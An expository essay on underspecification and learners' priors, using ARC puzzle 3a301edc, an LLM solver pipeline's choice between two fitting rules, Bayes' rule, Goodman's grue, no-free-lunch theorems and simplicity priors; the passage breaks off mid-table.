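# Underspecification in reasoning tasks and the role of a learner's prior

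## Terms, and a puzzle that two rules fit

Underspecification is the condition in which two or more rules fit a set of examples equally well but disagree on new cases. It arises wherever a learner has to generalise from a few examples, such as a child who has heard a new word twice or a language model with three worked cases in its prompt. The examples eliminate most candidate rules, but several still fit. The learner's prior, which is its preference among rules before it sees the examples, then determines which one it adopts.

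People who share a prior rarely notice underspecification, because they all quickly infer the same rule and it feels like the only one. It becomes visible when a learner with a different prior sees the same examples. One grid puzzle, on which ten AI-written programs split nine to one, is a good first example.

The puzzle comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each ARC puzzle gives pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. A puzzle has two to ten training pairs, typically three, and usually one test grid, according to the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competitions. In the guide's toy example, each input is a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and the output is the whole grid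 filled with that colour. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, which the data files store as integers.

An answer counts only if its shape, colours and positions all match the key, so one wrong cell fails the puzzle. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on an ARC-solving program, describes a format with three tries per test grid and explains them as a way to compensate for possible ambiguity in the training examples, though two tries are now usual.

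### Four cells or five

Puzzle 3a301edc has five training pairs. Each input shows a small block of one colour inside a larger region of another. The output surrounds the region with a border in the inner block's colour. The hard part is working out the border's thickness. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes two rules that give the correct thickness for every training pair.

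The geometric rule sets the thickness to the side of the inner block if the block is square, and to the shorter side minus one if it is oblong. The arithmetic rule sets the thickness to the larger of two numbers: the gap between the inner block and the edge of the region around it, and the difference between the integer codes of the two colours. If the inner block is a single cell, the arithmetic rule sets the thickness to 1.

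| Pair | Inner block | Geometric rule | Arithmetic rule | Correct thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 4 × 3 | min(4, 3) − 1 = 2 | max(2, 1) = 2 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 1 × 1 | 1 | special case: 1 | 1 |
| Training 3 | 2 × 2 | 2 | max(1, 2) = 2 | 2 |
| Training 4 | 3 × 3 | 3 | max(2, 3) = 3 | 3 |
| Training 5 | 1 × 1 | 1 | special case: 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4 × 4 | 4 | max(1, 5) = 5 | 4 |

Both rules need a special case, so counting clauses does not show which is simpler. The "minus one" clause in the geometric rule is there only to fit a single training pair. The single-cell clause in the arithmetic rule is a similar patch. It is needed for the second pair, where the gap is 2 and the formula therefore cannot give less than 2, but the correct thickness is 1.

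If a reader finds subtracting colour codes silly, that is a view about what sort of rule a puzzle is likely to have, and nothing in the five pairs supports it. The view has some basis, since ARC Prize's guide notes that the matching of colours to integers is arbitrary, and a person looking at coloured squares has no codes to subtract.

People also read the puzzle differently. On the page where users report faults in ARC, petkish (2024) objected in *In 3a301edc first example solution does not match the pattern* that the oblong block in the first pair breaks the pattern of the other four, where the border's thickness equals the block's side. Others in the thread suggested that the thickness might always follow the size of the block, and that the edge of the grid cut the border short in the first pair. One commenter found this rule artificial, but it gives the correct answer on the test grid,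 where a border of four cells fits. This rule and the geometric one give different answers only for an oblong block with plenty of room around it, which the puzzle never shows, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which rule a solver used.

### What ten programs did with it

Moghe and Chin mainly wanted to know how far a cheap model could get on ARC with a better system built around it, rather than to study priors. They used DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning mode switched off and no fine-tuning on ARC puzzles.

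Their first system, the Explorer-Definer Pipeline, uses five copies of the model as explorers, which study the training pairs and describe the patterns they find. Five more copies, the definers, each read all the descriptions and write a Python program that turns an input grid into an output grid. The system then runs every program on the training inputs and scores it by the share of outputs it reproduces exactly.

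All five definers wrote the arithmetic rule for puzzle 3a301edc. Their programs all scored 100% on the training pairs, but each drew a border of five cells on the test grid, where the answer key has four.

If a program gets at least half of the training pairs right but not all of them, the pipeline sends it back to its definer once for correction, together with the failing input, the expected output and the program's actual output. A program with a perfect training score skips this step because it has no failing pair to send back. A longer correction loop would not have helped either, since the program makes no errors on the training pairs. Moghe and Chin write that "the disambiguation requires a prior over rule families".

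The other system, the Reflective Orchestrator, also lets each definer call for two new explorers and tell them what to look for or which ideas to drop. Four of the five definers wrote the arithmetic rule again. The fifth started with the same idea, came to doubt it and requested a new search. Its request included the false claim that the gap was 1 in every example, when the gaps were 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1. Moghe and Chin remark that this definer made arithmetic mistakes the other four did not. But the request also included the question of whether the rule depended on the inner block being square or oblong, and the new explorers returned the geometric rule.

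A definer's loop ends as soon as one of its programs scores 100% on the training pairs, so the doubt had to arise before this definer submitted a working version of the arithmetic rule.

The orchestrator now had five programs with perfect training scores and two tries. It breaks ties by the definers' order, and the two at the front of the queue had the arithmetic rule. A merging step rescued the answer. Before submitting, the system treats programs with identical test predictions as one candidate. Four borders of five cells collapsed into a single candidate, which left room for the border of four, and the system submitted both. (The pipeline has the same step, but there it merged five identical wrong answers into one wrong answer.)

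The orchestrator found both rules and submitted both without working out which was right. With only one try, it would have submitted the border of five cells and failed.

On ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles, the pipeline solved 57.5% and the orchestrator 67.25%, each with two tries. The same model answering directly, with one try, solved 15.5%. Moghe and Chin write that about 75% of the puzzles only the orchestrator solved follow the pattern of 3a301edc. But they counted the puzzles on which the winning definer had called for a new search, 30 out of 40. A definer may also call for a new search because its rule fails the training pairs, a more ordinary mistake. The count therefore does not establish how often ARC errors come from tied rules.

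The failure also doesn't measure what the best current models can do, since Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe the original ARC set as nearly saturated. They also say that ARC puzzles are generally underspecified, and give puzzle a85d4709 as another example. Its grids are three cells wide with one grey cell per row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of the row. Other researchers wrote a program to generate more examples of this puzzle. It uses rows of varying width, divides each row into three regions and picks the colour by the region containing the grey cell. This rule also fits the demonstrations, though Beger and colleagues think a solver would have little reason to arrive at it.

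### The terms, and Bayes' rule

A *rule*, or hypothesis, is any function a learner could adopt to explain the examples and answer new cases. The geometric rule, the arithmetic rule and "the thickness equals the gap" are all rules in this sense. *Training fit* is how well a rule reproduces the examples. The gap rule gets two of the five thicknesses right and the other two rules get all five, so training fit eliminates the gap rule but can't distinguish between the other two. The *intended rule* is the one the puzzle's designer had in mind, which the answer key shows is the geometric rule or something close to it. An *unintended rule*, such as the arithmetic rule, fits every example but is not what the designer meant.

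Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how a prior and a set of examples combine. Write $h$ for a rule and $D$ for the examples. Then

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior probability of the rule. $P(D \mid h)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the examples if the rule is true. $P(h \mid D)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of the rule given the examples. The denominator $P(D)$ is the probability of the examples averaged over all the rules, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls "likelihood" an unfortunate but now unavoidable term. In everyday English, it suggests the probability of the rule rather than of the examples.

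Some invented numbers show what the formula does to the puzzle. Suppose a learner starts with 2% of its belief on the geometric rule, 8% on the arithmetic rule and 90% on rules that get at least one training pair wrong. Given the inputs, the geometric and arithmetic rules both predict the five outputs with certainty, so each has a likelihood of 1. Every other rule has a likelihood of 0. The denominator is then 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, and the posteriors are 20% and 80%. The examples have made both rules ten times as probable as they were. They have not touched the ratio between them, as one can see by dividing Bayes' rule for the geometric rule $g$ by Bayes' rule for the arithmetic rule $a$:

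$$\frac{P(g \mid D)}{P(a \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid g)}{P(D \mid a)} \times \frac{P(g)}{P(a)}.$$

When the likelihoods are equal, the first factor on the right is 1 and the learner ends with the odds it began with. Adding a thousand more pairs on which the two rules agree would not change those odds, but one pair like the test pair, with its answer shown, would be enough to decide between the rules. The argument applies to much more than grids, and there is a proof that fit to the training data cannot break such ties.

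The likelihoods are equal here because each rule only has to turn given inputs into outputs. If the rule also influences which examples the learner sees, two rules that both fit can have different likelihoods. For example, a designer with shapes in mind has more reason to include one oblong block among the squares than a designer with colour codes in mind. A learner could count the oblong block as evidence for the geometric rule, but only by assuming something about how designers choose examples, and the learner can't get that assumption from the five pairs either.

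*Inductive bias* is everything other than the examples that makes a learner favour one rule over another. It includes the learner's architecture, training method and earlier training. How the puzzle is presented can also affect which rules the learner considers. Moghe and Chin gave the model its grids as text, in which a colour code is as easy to pick up as a shape. They suggest also showing the explorers images, but did not try it.

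A language model's "prior" here means the ranking of rules that its behaviour implies, since it stores no explicit table of rules and probabilities. Nine of the ten definers settled on the arithmetic rule, so their choices rank it above the geometric one. This does not mean the prior is 90%, because the definers within each system started from the same explorers' write-ups and their choices were far from independent.

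### Two priors in one language model

The word "prior" is ambiguous for language models because they learn in two different ways. During training, a network starts with random weights and adjusts them until it predicts a vast body of text well. What it learns from that text depends on its architecture and training method, which together make up the untrained network's prior. Later, a user gives the trained model a prompt with a few examples, and the model picks up the pattern without changing its weights. This is *in-context learning*, and it depends on the trained model's prior, meaning whatever preferences among rules it acquired in training. The definers that chose colour arithmetic were learning in context.

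*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from a network trained from scratch. Networks trained from scratch often rely on shallow heuristics and fail to recombine parts they have already learned. Pretraining can give a network biases towards rule-like behaviour, including the ability to infer a pattern from a few cases. So an experiment on small, freshly initialised networks is evidence about the untrained network's prior, but may be weak evidence of how a large, fully trained model will interpret an ambiguous prompt.

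How could training on text produce a prior over rules at all? *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives an idealised answer. Suppose training consists of many tasks drawn from some distribution. A network that predicts as well as possible across those tasks has to weigh the rules by how often they occurred and how well they fit the current examples. In symbols, its prediction $y$ for a new input $x$ approximates

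$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid D).$$

On the invented numbers above, such a network would put 80% on a border of five cells and 20% on a border of four. It never carries out the sum explicitly. Instead, it works out the inference once, in training, and reuses the result on every prompt, which researchers call amortised inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses much the same model, with "concepts" in place of rules. The network acquires concepts in pretraining, and a prompt raises the probability of those that match it.

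*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) links the two levels. It compares trained networks with two Bayesian predictors. A memorising predictor treats every new prompt as coming from one of the training tasks, while a generalising predictor allows for any task in the wider range from which those were drawn. The two can therefore give different answers from the same few examples. The networks' behaviour moved between the two as training tasks became more varied and training went on longer. The paper treats pretraining as a kind of Bayesian updating that comes to favour one predictor over the other, and the favoured predictor then supplies the prior for the prompt.

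Researchers can also intervene on either prior separately. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports on a model trained only on synthetic sequences from a source the researchers designed. Everything the model can infer about language from a prompt therefore depends on a trained prior whose structure is known. The paper contrasts this with work by McCoy and Griffiths, who instilled a preference for certain formal languages in a network before training it on English, which changed the bias the network brought to its training text.

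*Fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on new examples, falls between these cases. It changes the weights, as the original training did, but it starts from a network that already has strong tendencies from that training. When two rules fit the new examples equally well, these tendencies can help determine which rule the model learns.

The Bayesian picture is an idealisation that real models depart from. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work that derived a condition every exact Bayesian predictor must meet when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, if further examples are sampled from the predictor's own predictions and added to those it has already seen, its forecast should not change on average. Language models violate this condition. The paper therefore uses Bayes' rule as a benchmark for a network, without assuming that the network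 follows it.

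## The argument that fit alone cannot choose a rule

The two rules for puzzle 3a301edc tied because each predicts all five outputs with certainty, but a tie doesn't require certainty. Suppose the examples $D$ are $n$ pairs of inputs and outputs, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, and the pairs are independent of one another once the rule is known. The likelihood of a rule $h$ is then a product with two factors for each pair:

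$$P(D \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid h)\,P(y_i \mid x_i, h).$$

The first factor is the probability of getting that input if the rule is true. Usually the inputs don't depend on the rule, so this factor is the same for every rule and cancels when one rule's likelihood is divided by another's. That leaves the second factor, the probability of the output given the input and the rule, which is what training fit measures.

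If the outputs contain no errors, the second factor is 1 on every pair for a rule that reproduces them all. Suppose instead that there are two possible outputs and each example has the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$. A rule that disagrees with $k$ of the $n$ examples has a likelihood proportional to $\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$. Two rules that disagree with the same number of examples therefore have the same likelihood, even if they disagree with different ones. Their posterior odds equal their prior odds, as was the case for the two border rules.

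The argument involves two claims that are easily confused. The first is that fit cannot choose between rules that fit the data equally well, which is true by definition. The second is that such ties are common and that the tied rules disagree on cases that matter. This is an empirical claim, and it is false for some learners. For example, a learner that considers only straight lines through the origin needs just one error-free point away from the origin to settle on a rule.

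Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give an image-recognition example in which the second claim is plausible. Photographs of birds tend to have nature in the background, and photographs of cars tend to have cities. A classifier can therefore often get the label right from either the object or the background, and the two rules give different labels only for images like a bird in a street. Whether this matters depends on the use, since a classifier that will only be given birds in woods can safely rely on the trees.

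### Hume's problem and Goodman's

The argument's philosophical source is David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40, in which he denies that experience gives any reason for conclusions about things nobody has yet experienced. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reconstruct Hume's argument as a dilemma. Logic alone can't show that inference from past cases will work, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it will fail. Experience can't show it either, because the argument that such inference will keep working because it has worked so far is itself an inference from past cases.

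Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), would remain even if someone solved Hume's problem. If we knew that past patterns will continue, we would still have to know which pattern to continue, because any set of observations contains many.

Goodman's example uses an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future date $t$, or if it is blue and not examined before $t$. Nothing has to change colour at $t$. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald dug up after $t$. No number of emeralds examined before $t$ can show which is right.

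The obvious objection to "grue", that its definition contains a date, depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" means blue if examined before $t$, and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) also lists attempts to exclude "grue" by restricting how predicates may be defined, or by calling the property unnatural.

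Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched, and we should prefer it when the two conflict. In the terms used here, entrenchment is a prior that a community inherits from its linguistic habits.

The main reply to the appeal to entrenchment is that people's past use of a word gives no reason to expect emeralds to conform to it. A community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would so far have been right about emeralds exactly as often as we have, and entrenchment would entitle its members to expect blue ones after $t$. I think the reply is right if the aim is to show that "green" will go on succeeding, but this wasn't quite Goodman's aim.

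Speaks explains that Goodman thought Hume's problem had no answer and needed none. A deduction is valid because it conforms to the rules of logic, and Goodman wanted comparable rules for induction, drawn from how people already make inductions. Goodman (1984) still argued decades later that a valid induction needs "right categorization", and that a system of categories is neither true nor false. On that view, examples alone cannot supply the categories.

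### A learner with no preferences

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell considered a learning program with no preference for any rule over another. The program starts with every possible rule, deletes those that conflict with the examples, and classifies new cases by a vote among the remaining rules.

Rules over three bits are enough to show the result. There are eight possible inputs, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Suppose the program has seen 000, 001, 010 and 011, all with output 0, and 100, with output 1. The other three inputs remain unseen, so $2^3 = 8$ rules still fit. Most people would probably guess the one that copies the first bit.

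| The output is 1 when | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the first bit is 1, except for 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the first bit is 1, except for 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the first bit is 1, except for 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the first bit is 1 and the second is 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the first bit is 1 and the third is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the first bit is 1 and the other two match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
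| the input is 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column has four 1s and four 0s, so the rules that fit are evenly split on every unseen input. This holds for any set of examples, because every rule that fits can be paired with another that differs from it only on the unseen input in question. A sixth example would halve the list, but the remaining rules would still be evenly split on each of the two unseen inputs. The program can identify the rule only once it has seen all eight inputs, when there is nothing left to predict.

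The program can break the tie by preferring some rows to others. If it assigns half of its probability to the first row and splits the rest equally among the other seven, it predicts a 1 for input 101 with a probability of about 71%. The five examples don't support that preference over the opposite one.

Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) extended the point from voting to every possible learning algorithm. The result is the best-known "no-free-lunch" theorem. It concerns error on inputs outside the training set, since a learner can get the training inputs right by memorising their answers.

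Suppose an algorithm that has seen the five examples answers 1, 1, 1 on the unseen inputs. Of the eight rules, one makes all three answers correct, three make two correct, three make one correct, and one makes none correct. The average is one and a half out of three, the same as for coin-flipping. Any other set of answers gives the same counts, though from different rules, so every algorithm has the same average.

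Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short general proof in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If all functions are equally probable, the output for an unseen input is independent of every output the learner has seen. Any guess is therefore wrong with probability $1 - 1/|Y|$, where $|Y|$ is the number of possible outputs.

The theorem applies even to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between algorithms. A researcher trains each algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one with the most errors. Wolpert showed that the two methods do equally well outside the training set when their results are averaged over all functions.

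### The objection to the uniform average

Few people would choose an algorithm by anti-cross-validation. Critics of the no-free-lunch theorem object that it averages over all functions with equal weight, which amounts to a very odd prior. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, someone with this prior who had seen a blue sky for a thousand years would consider a green sky just as likely as a blue one tomorrow.

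Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested this prior against real data. Almost every dataset with uniformly random labels is incompressible, so no description of the labels is much shorter than a plain list. The researchers trained neural networks on image and tabular datasets and used the networks to encode the labels. For most of the tabular datasets, and for two standard image collections, the encoding was much shorter than the list, even after counting the bits needed to describe the network. Labels this compressible would be extremely unlikely if they were drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models.

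Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the uniform distribution was a mathematical tool and was never meant as a belief about the world. Showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed also doesn't show which algorithm suits them. Lattimore and Hutter, who favour a simplicity prior, partly agree, granting that all algorithms also do equally well under some non-uniform distributions.

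Wolpert's other defence is less convincing. He averages over all possible priors and finds that as many favour one algorithm as its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the equal weighting from rules to priors, where it needs justification just as much. They put the burden of proof on Wolpert and keep a weaker theorem that needs no averaging. Under this theorem, any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. For example, if the true rule in the table is the last one, a learner that copies the first bit gets all three unseen inputs wrong, while a learner that answers 0 by default gets them all right.

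The critics seem to be right about the uniform average, but underspecification doesn't depend on it. The derivation of the posterior odds compared two rules and used no average. Goldblum and colleagues' remedy is also a prior, one that favours rules with short descriptions. Their evidence undermines the pessimistic reading of the theorem, on which no prior deserves more trust than any other, but a learner still needs a prior.

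### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning works, seems to offer a more direct challenge. It contains many proofs that a rule with good training fit will also do well on new cases. Goldblum and colleagues use one of the simplest. Let $\hat{R}(h)$ be a rule's error rate on $n$ training examples, and $R(h)$ its expected error rate on new cases from the same source. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule satisfies

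$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The guarantee includes a prior $P(h)$, a weight that someone must assign to each rule before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs, but it determines which rules the guarantee is useful for.

Suppose a learner gives equal weight to a million rules and sees 10,000 examples. With 99% probability, no rule's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than about 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A larger version of Mitchell's unbiased learner would give equal weight to every Boolean function of 20 bits. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ of these functions, which raises the margin from 0.03 to about 6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

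*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) draws the same lesson from the theory as a whole.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that a method can be justified relative to a class of rules, but that no class is justified absolutely.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't regard this as a defect. On their account, a method such as "choose the rule in the class with the fewest training errors" takes two inputs, the data and the class. With enough data, this method does almost as well as the best rule in the class, while choosing the rule with the most training errors ends up close to the worst. Good fit is therefore better than bad fit, contrary to what the averaged theorem might suggest, but this doesn't help in choosing between rules that fit equally well.

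The guarantee has another condition, that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of what happens without it. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the true rule again copies the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, every output is 0. A learner that prefers simple rules will probably conclude that the output is always 0, and will then get all eight remaining strings wrong. If a coin toss decides which strings the learner sees, the same learner will very probably find the true rule. (They add that with so few strings, the result depends on how one measures simplicity, and that the effect is more reliable with a thousand or more.)

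Wolpert also objects that many guarantees of this kind fix the true function and average over the datasets it might have produced, whereas a real learner has one known dataset and an unknown function. He argues that turning such a guarantee into a statement about the learner's situation requires an assumption about which functions are probable, however large the space of inputs.

### Held-out tests

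In practice, people rarely rely on training fit alone. They set some examples aside and prefer the model that does best on those, which protects well against models that have merely memorised their training data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a researcher used 20,000 held-out cases to choose among 100 million models, there is a more than 99% probability that the chosen model's error rate on further cases of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-out cases.

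But held-out cases can only distinguish two rules if the rules disagree on some of them. If a fraction $p$ of the cases from some source separate the rules, the chance that $m$ held-out cases include none of these is $(1-p)^m$. When one case in a thousand separates them, a test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing the difference, and a test of 5,000 has a chance of less than 1%. If the source never produces a separating case, no test drawn from it will help, whatever its size. Holding back one of the five training pairs in puzzle 3a301edc would not have helped to choose between the two rules, because both get every pair right.

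Teney and colleagues therefore reject the advice, which they find in some of the literature, to choose a model for unfamiliar data by its accuracy on familiar data. Someone has to add information, such as a test set from different conditions or an expert's knowledge that "bird" refers to the animal and not to its surroundings. A few labelled photographs of birds in streets would be enough, but to collect them, a researcher must already suspect that the model is using the background.

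### When data overwhelms the prior

A Bayesian can object that priors matter less than this argument suggests, because enough evidence eventually outweighs them. Suppose there are two possible labels and each example has a 10% chance of carrying the wrong one. An example on which two rules disagree then multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1 = 9$ in favour of the rule that matches its label. A learner that starts out a million to one against the true rule needs only seven of these examples in a row to match that rule before favouring it by nearly five to one. If the labels contain no errors, one example on which the rules disagree is enough.

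This works for any prior that gives the true rule some weight, as long as the list of rules is finite and the separating examples keep coming. A rule with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. For richer sets of rules, the results that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite show that, under weak conditions, one can choose a prior so that the posterior concentrates around the truth, whichever member of the set that is, but they don't guarantee this for every prior.

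The objection holds only for examples on which the rules disagree. If the rules differ only on inputs that the source never produces, the odds between them stay at their prior values, however many examples the learner sees.

The prior also affects how much evidence a learner needs. The unbiased learner gives each of the 256 three-bit rules a weight of 1/256, so the true rule always has some weight and the posterior eventually settles on it. But this takes all eight inputs, because until then the rules that fit the data are evenly split between 0 and 1 on every unseen input. A learner with a good prior could have been right after five. An ARC puzzle has only a few training pairs, which provide little evidence to correct a bad prior.

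### The size principle

The main qualification is that $P(x_i \mid h)$, the probability of getting a particular input if the rule is true, which cancelled at the start, does not cancel when the rule affects which examples turn up. This might happen if the designer of puzzle 3a301edc included the oblong block with shapes in mind.

The standard illustration is the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers belong to it. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, use the game to compare people with language models. Their main Bayesian model assumes that the examples come uniformly at random from the concept. If a concept $h$ contains $|h|$ numbers, each example then has a probability of $1/|h|$, and $n$ examples have a likelihood of

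$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

if they all belong to $h$, and zero otherwise. Smaller concepts that contain all the examples have higher likelihoods, which is the size principle.

Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. They fit both the powers of two from 2 to 64, a concept with 6 members, and the even numbers up to 100, a concept with 50. One example favours the powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour them by $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800 to 1. If the concept were the even numbers, four random draws would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. A learner would need a very strong prior for even numbers to still favour them.

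Even with the size principle, a learner needs a prior against arbitrary lists of numbers. The set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 is smaller than the set of powers of two, so its likelihood is about five times as high. A learner that went by likelihood alone would always choose the exact set of examples it had seen, and would never generalise to 4 or 32.

The size principle also depends on how someone picked the examples. Suppose a person picks numbers at random from 1 to 100, rather than from the concept, and reports whether each one belongs to it. The chance of picking 16 is now 1/100 whichever concept is true, and 16 belongs to both. If the same four numbers come up, the likelihoods are equal, and the odds of 4,800 to 1 become even. Bazigaran and Sohn also test a version of their model without the size principle, in which the likelihood depends only on whether the examples belong to the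 concept.

Even small changes to the sampling procedure change the odds. If the person draws from the concept but never repeats a number, four examples favour the powers of two by about 15,000 to 1. The list "2, 8, 16, 64" is the same in all these cases, so the learner's assumption about sampling has to come from something other than the list.

The size principle usually can't favor one rule over another when the examples are pairs of inputs and outputs. Every rule in the three-bit table gives one output for each of the eight inputs, so every rule consists of eight pairs. If the inputs are drawn at random, each pair has a probability of 1/8 under every rule it fits, and five examples have a likelihood of $(1/8)^5$ under every rule that fits them all. The rules would differ in size if the learner saw only inputs whose output is 1, because the first rule in the table has four of those and the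 last has one.

Fit can also distinguish between rules when one of them leaves the output partly open. Suppose that in every example the output is double the input. "Double the input" predicts each output with certainty, while "output any even number up to 100" gives it a probability of only 1/50 if all the even numbers are equally likely. With a few examples, the more specific rule soon fits much better. But the geometric and arithmetic rules in puzzle 3a301edc each determine the thickness of the border completely, so fit can't separate them in this way.

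## Simplicity as a prior, and the language it depends on

When several rules fit the examples equally well, the usual advice is to choose the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. The standard measure of simplicity is the length of a rule's shortest description. But that length depends on the language used for the description, so the simpler of two rules in one language can be the more complex in another.

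### Description length as a prior

The mathematical version replaces descriptions with computer programs. Choose a *universal* machine $U$, meaning one that can imitate any other computer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

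Ray Solomonoff had built a prior on the same idea by 1964. Imagine feeding the machine with coin tosses, one bit per toss. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The probability that the output begins with $x$, in the notation of *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, is therefore

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

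where the sum covers every program whose output starts with $x$, each cut off at the last bit the machine needs to read. This is the *Solomonoff prior*. To predict the next symbol, a learner divides the value of $M$ for the longer string by its value for the string so far. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the prior as a compromise between Occam's razor and a principle of Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that fits the data. Long programs stay in the sum, but each extra bit halves their weight.

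The corresponding prior over rules gives a rule $h$ a weight of about $2^{-K(h)}$. If two rules $g$ and $a$ fit the examples equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, so

$$\frac{P(g \mid D)}{P(a \mid D)} = 2^{K(a)-K(g)}.$$

A rule that is ten bits shorter than its rival is about a thousand times as probable.

No program can compute $K$ for every string. One could run all the short programs and see which of them print $x$, but some would never stop, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually finish. *Minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen developed, is a more practical relative. In its simplest form, the learner picks the rule that minimises

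$$L(h) + L(D \mid h), \qquad L(D \mid h) = -\log_2 P(D \mid h).$$

The first term is the length of the rule in a code that the researcher chooses. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the data for someone who already has the rule, so a short rule that is often wrong has a large second term. When two rules predict every output with certainty, the second term is zero for both, and the shorter rule has the lower total. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam’s Razor*, notes that Rissanen took inspiration from Kolmogorov complexity but changed nearly everything about it, and that his approach measures the complexity of whole families of rules.

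Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, apply compression to grid puzzles. Their solver, AlexNot, contains no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples. It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original ARC set, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The solver also relies on pattern-matchers to guide its search. Case and Danger based these on "core knowledge", the concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting.

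### Two rules for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16

Most people continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each term is double the one before. But the same five numbers also begin another sequence. Put $n$ points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside the circle, having placed the points so that no three lines cross at the same spot. Without any lines there is one region. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses on the way. There are $\binom{n}{2}$ lines, and every set of four points produces exactly one crossing, so the total is

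$$\binom{n}{4} + \binom{n}{2} + 1.$$

This gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, and 15 + 15 + 1 = 31 for six.

The two rules agree for the first five terms because both sum entries from the same row of Pascal's triangle. The doubling rule, $2^{n-1}$, sums the whole row with $n$ entries, and the circle rule sums only the first five. The sixth row is the first with more than five entries, and its extra entry is 1, so the rules first differ at $n = 6$, by 1.

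To compare their lengths, suppose a language uses five bits for each symbol, enough for 32 different symbols. Multiplying out the circle formula gives a polynomial of degree four, which can be written compactly in 29 symbols as ((((n−6)×n+23)×n−18)×n+24)÷24.

| Operations in the language | Doubling | Circle regions | Prior odds | Next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
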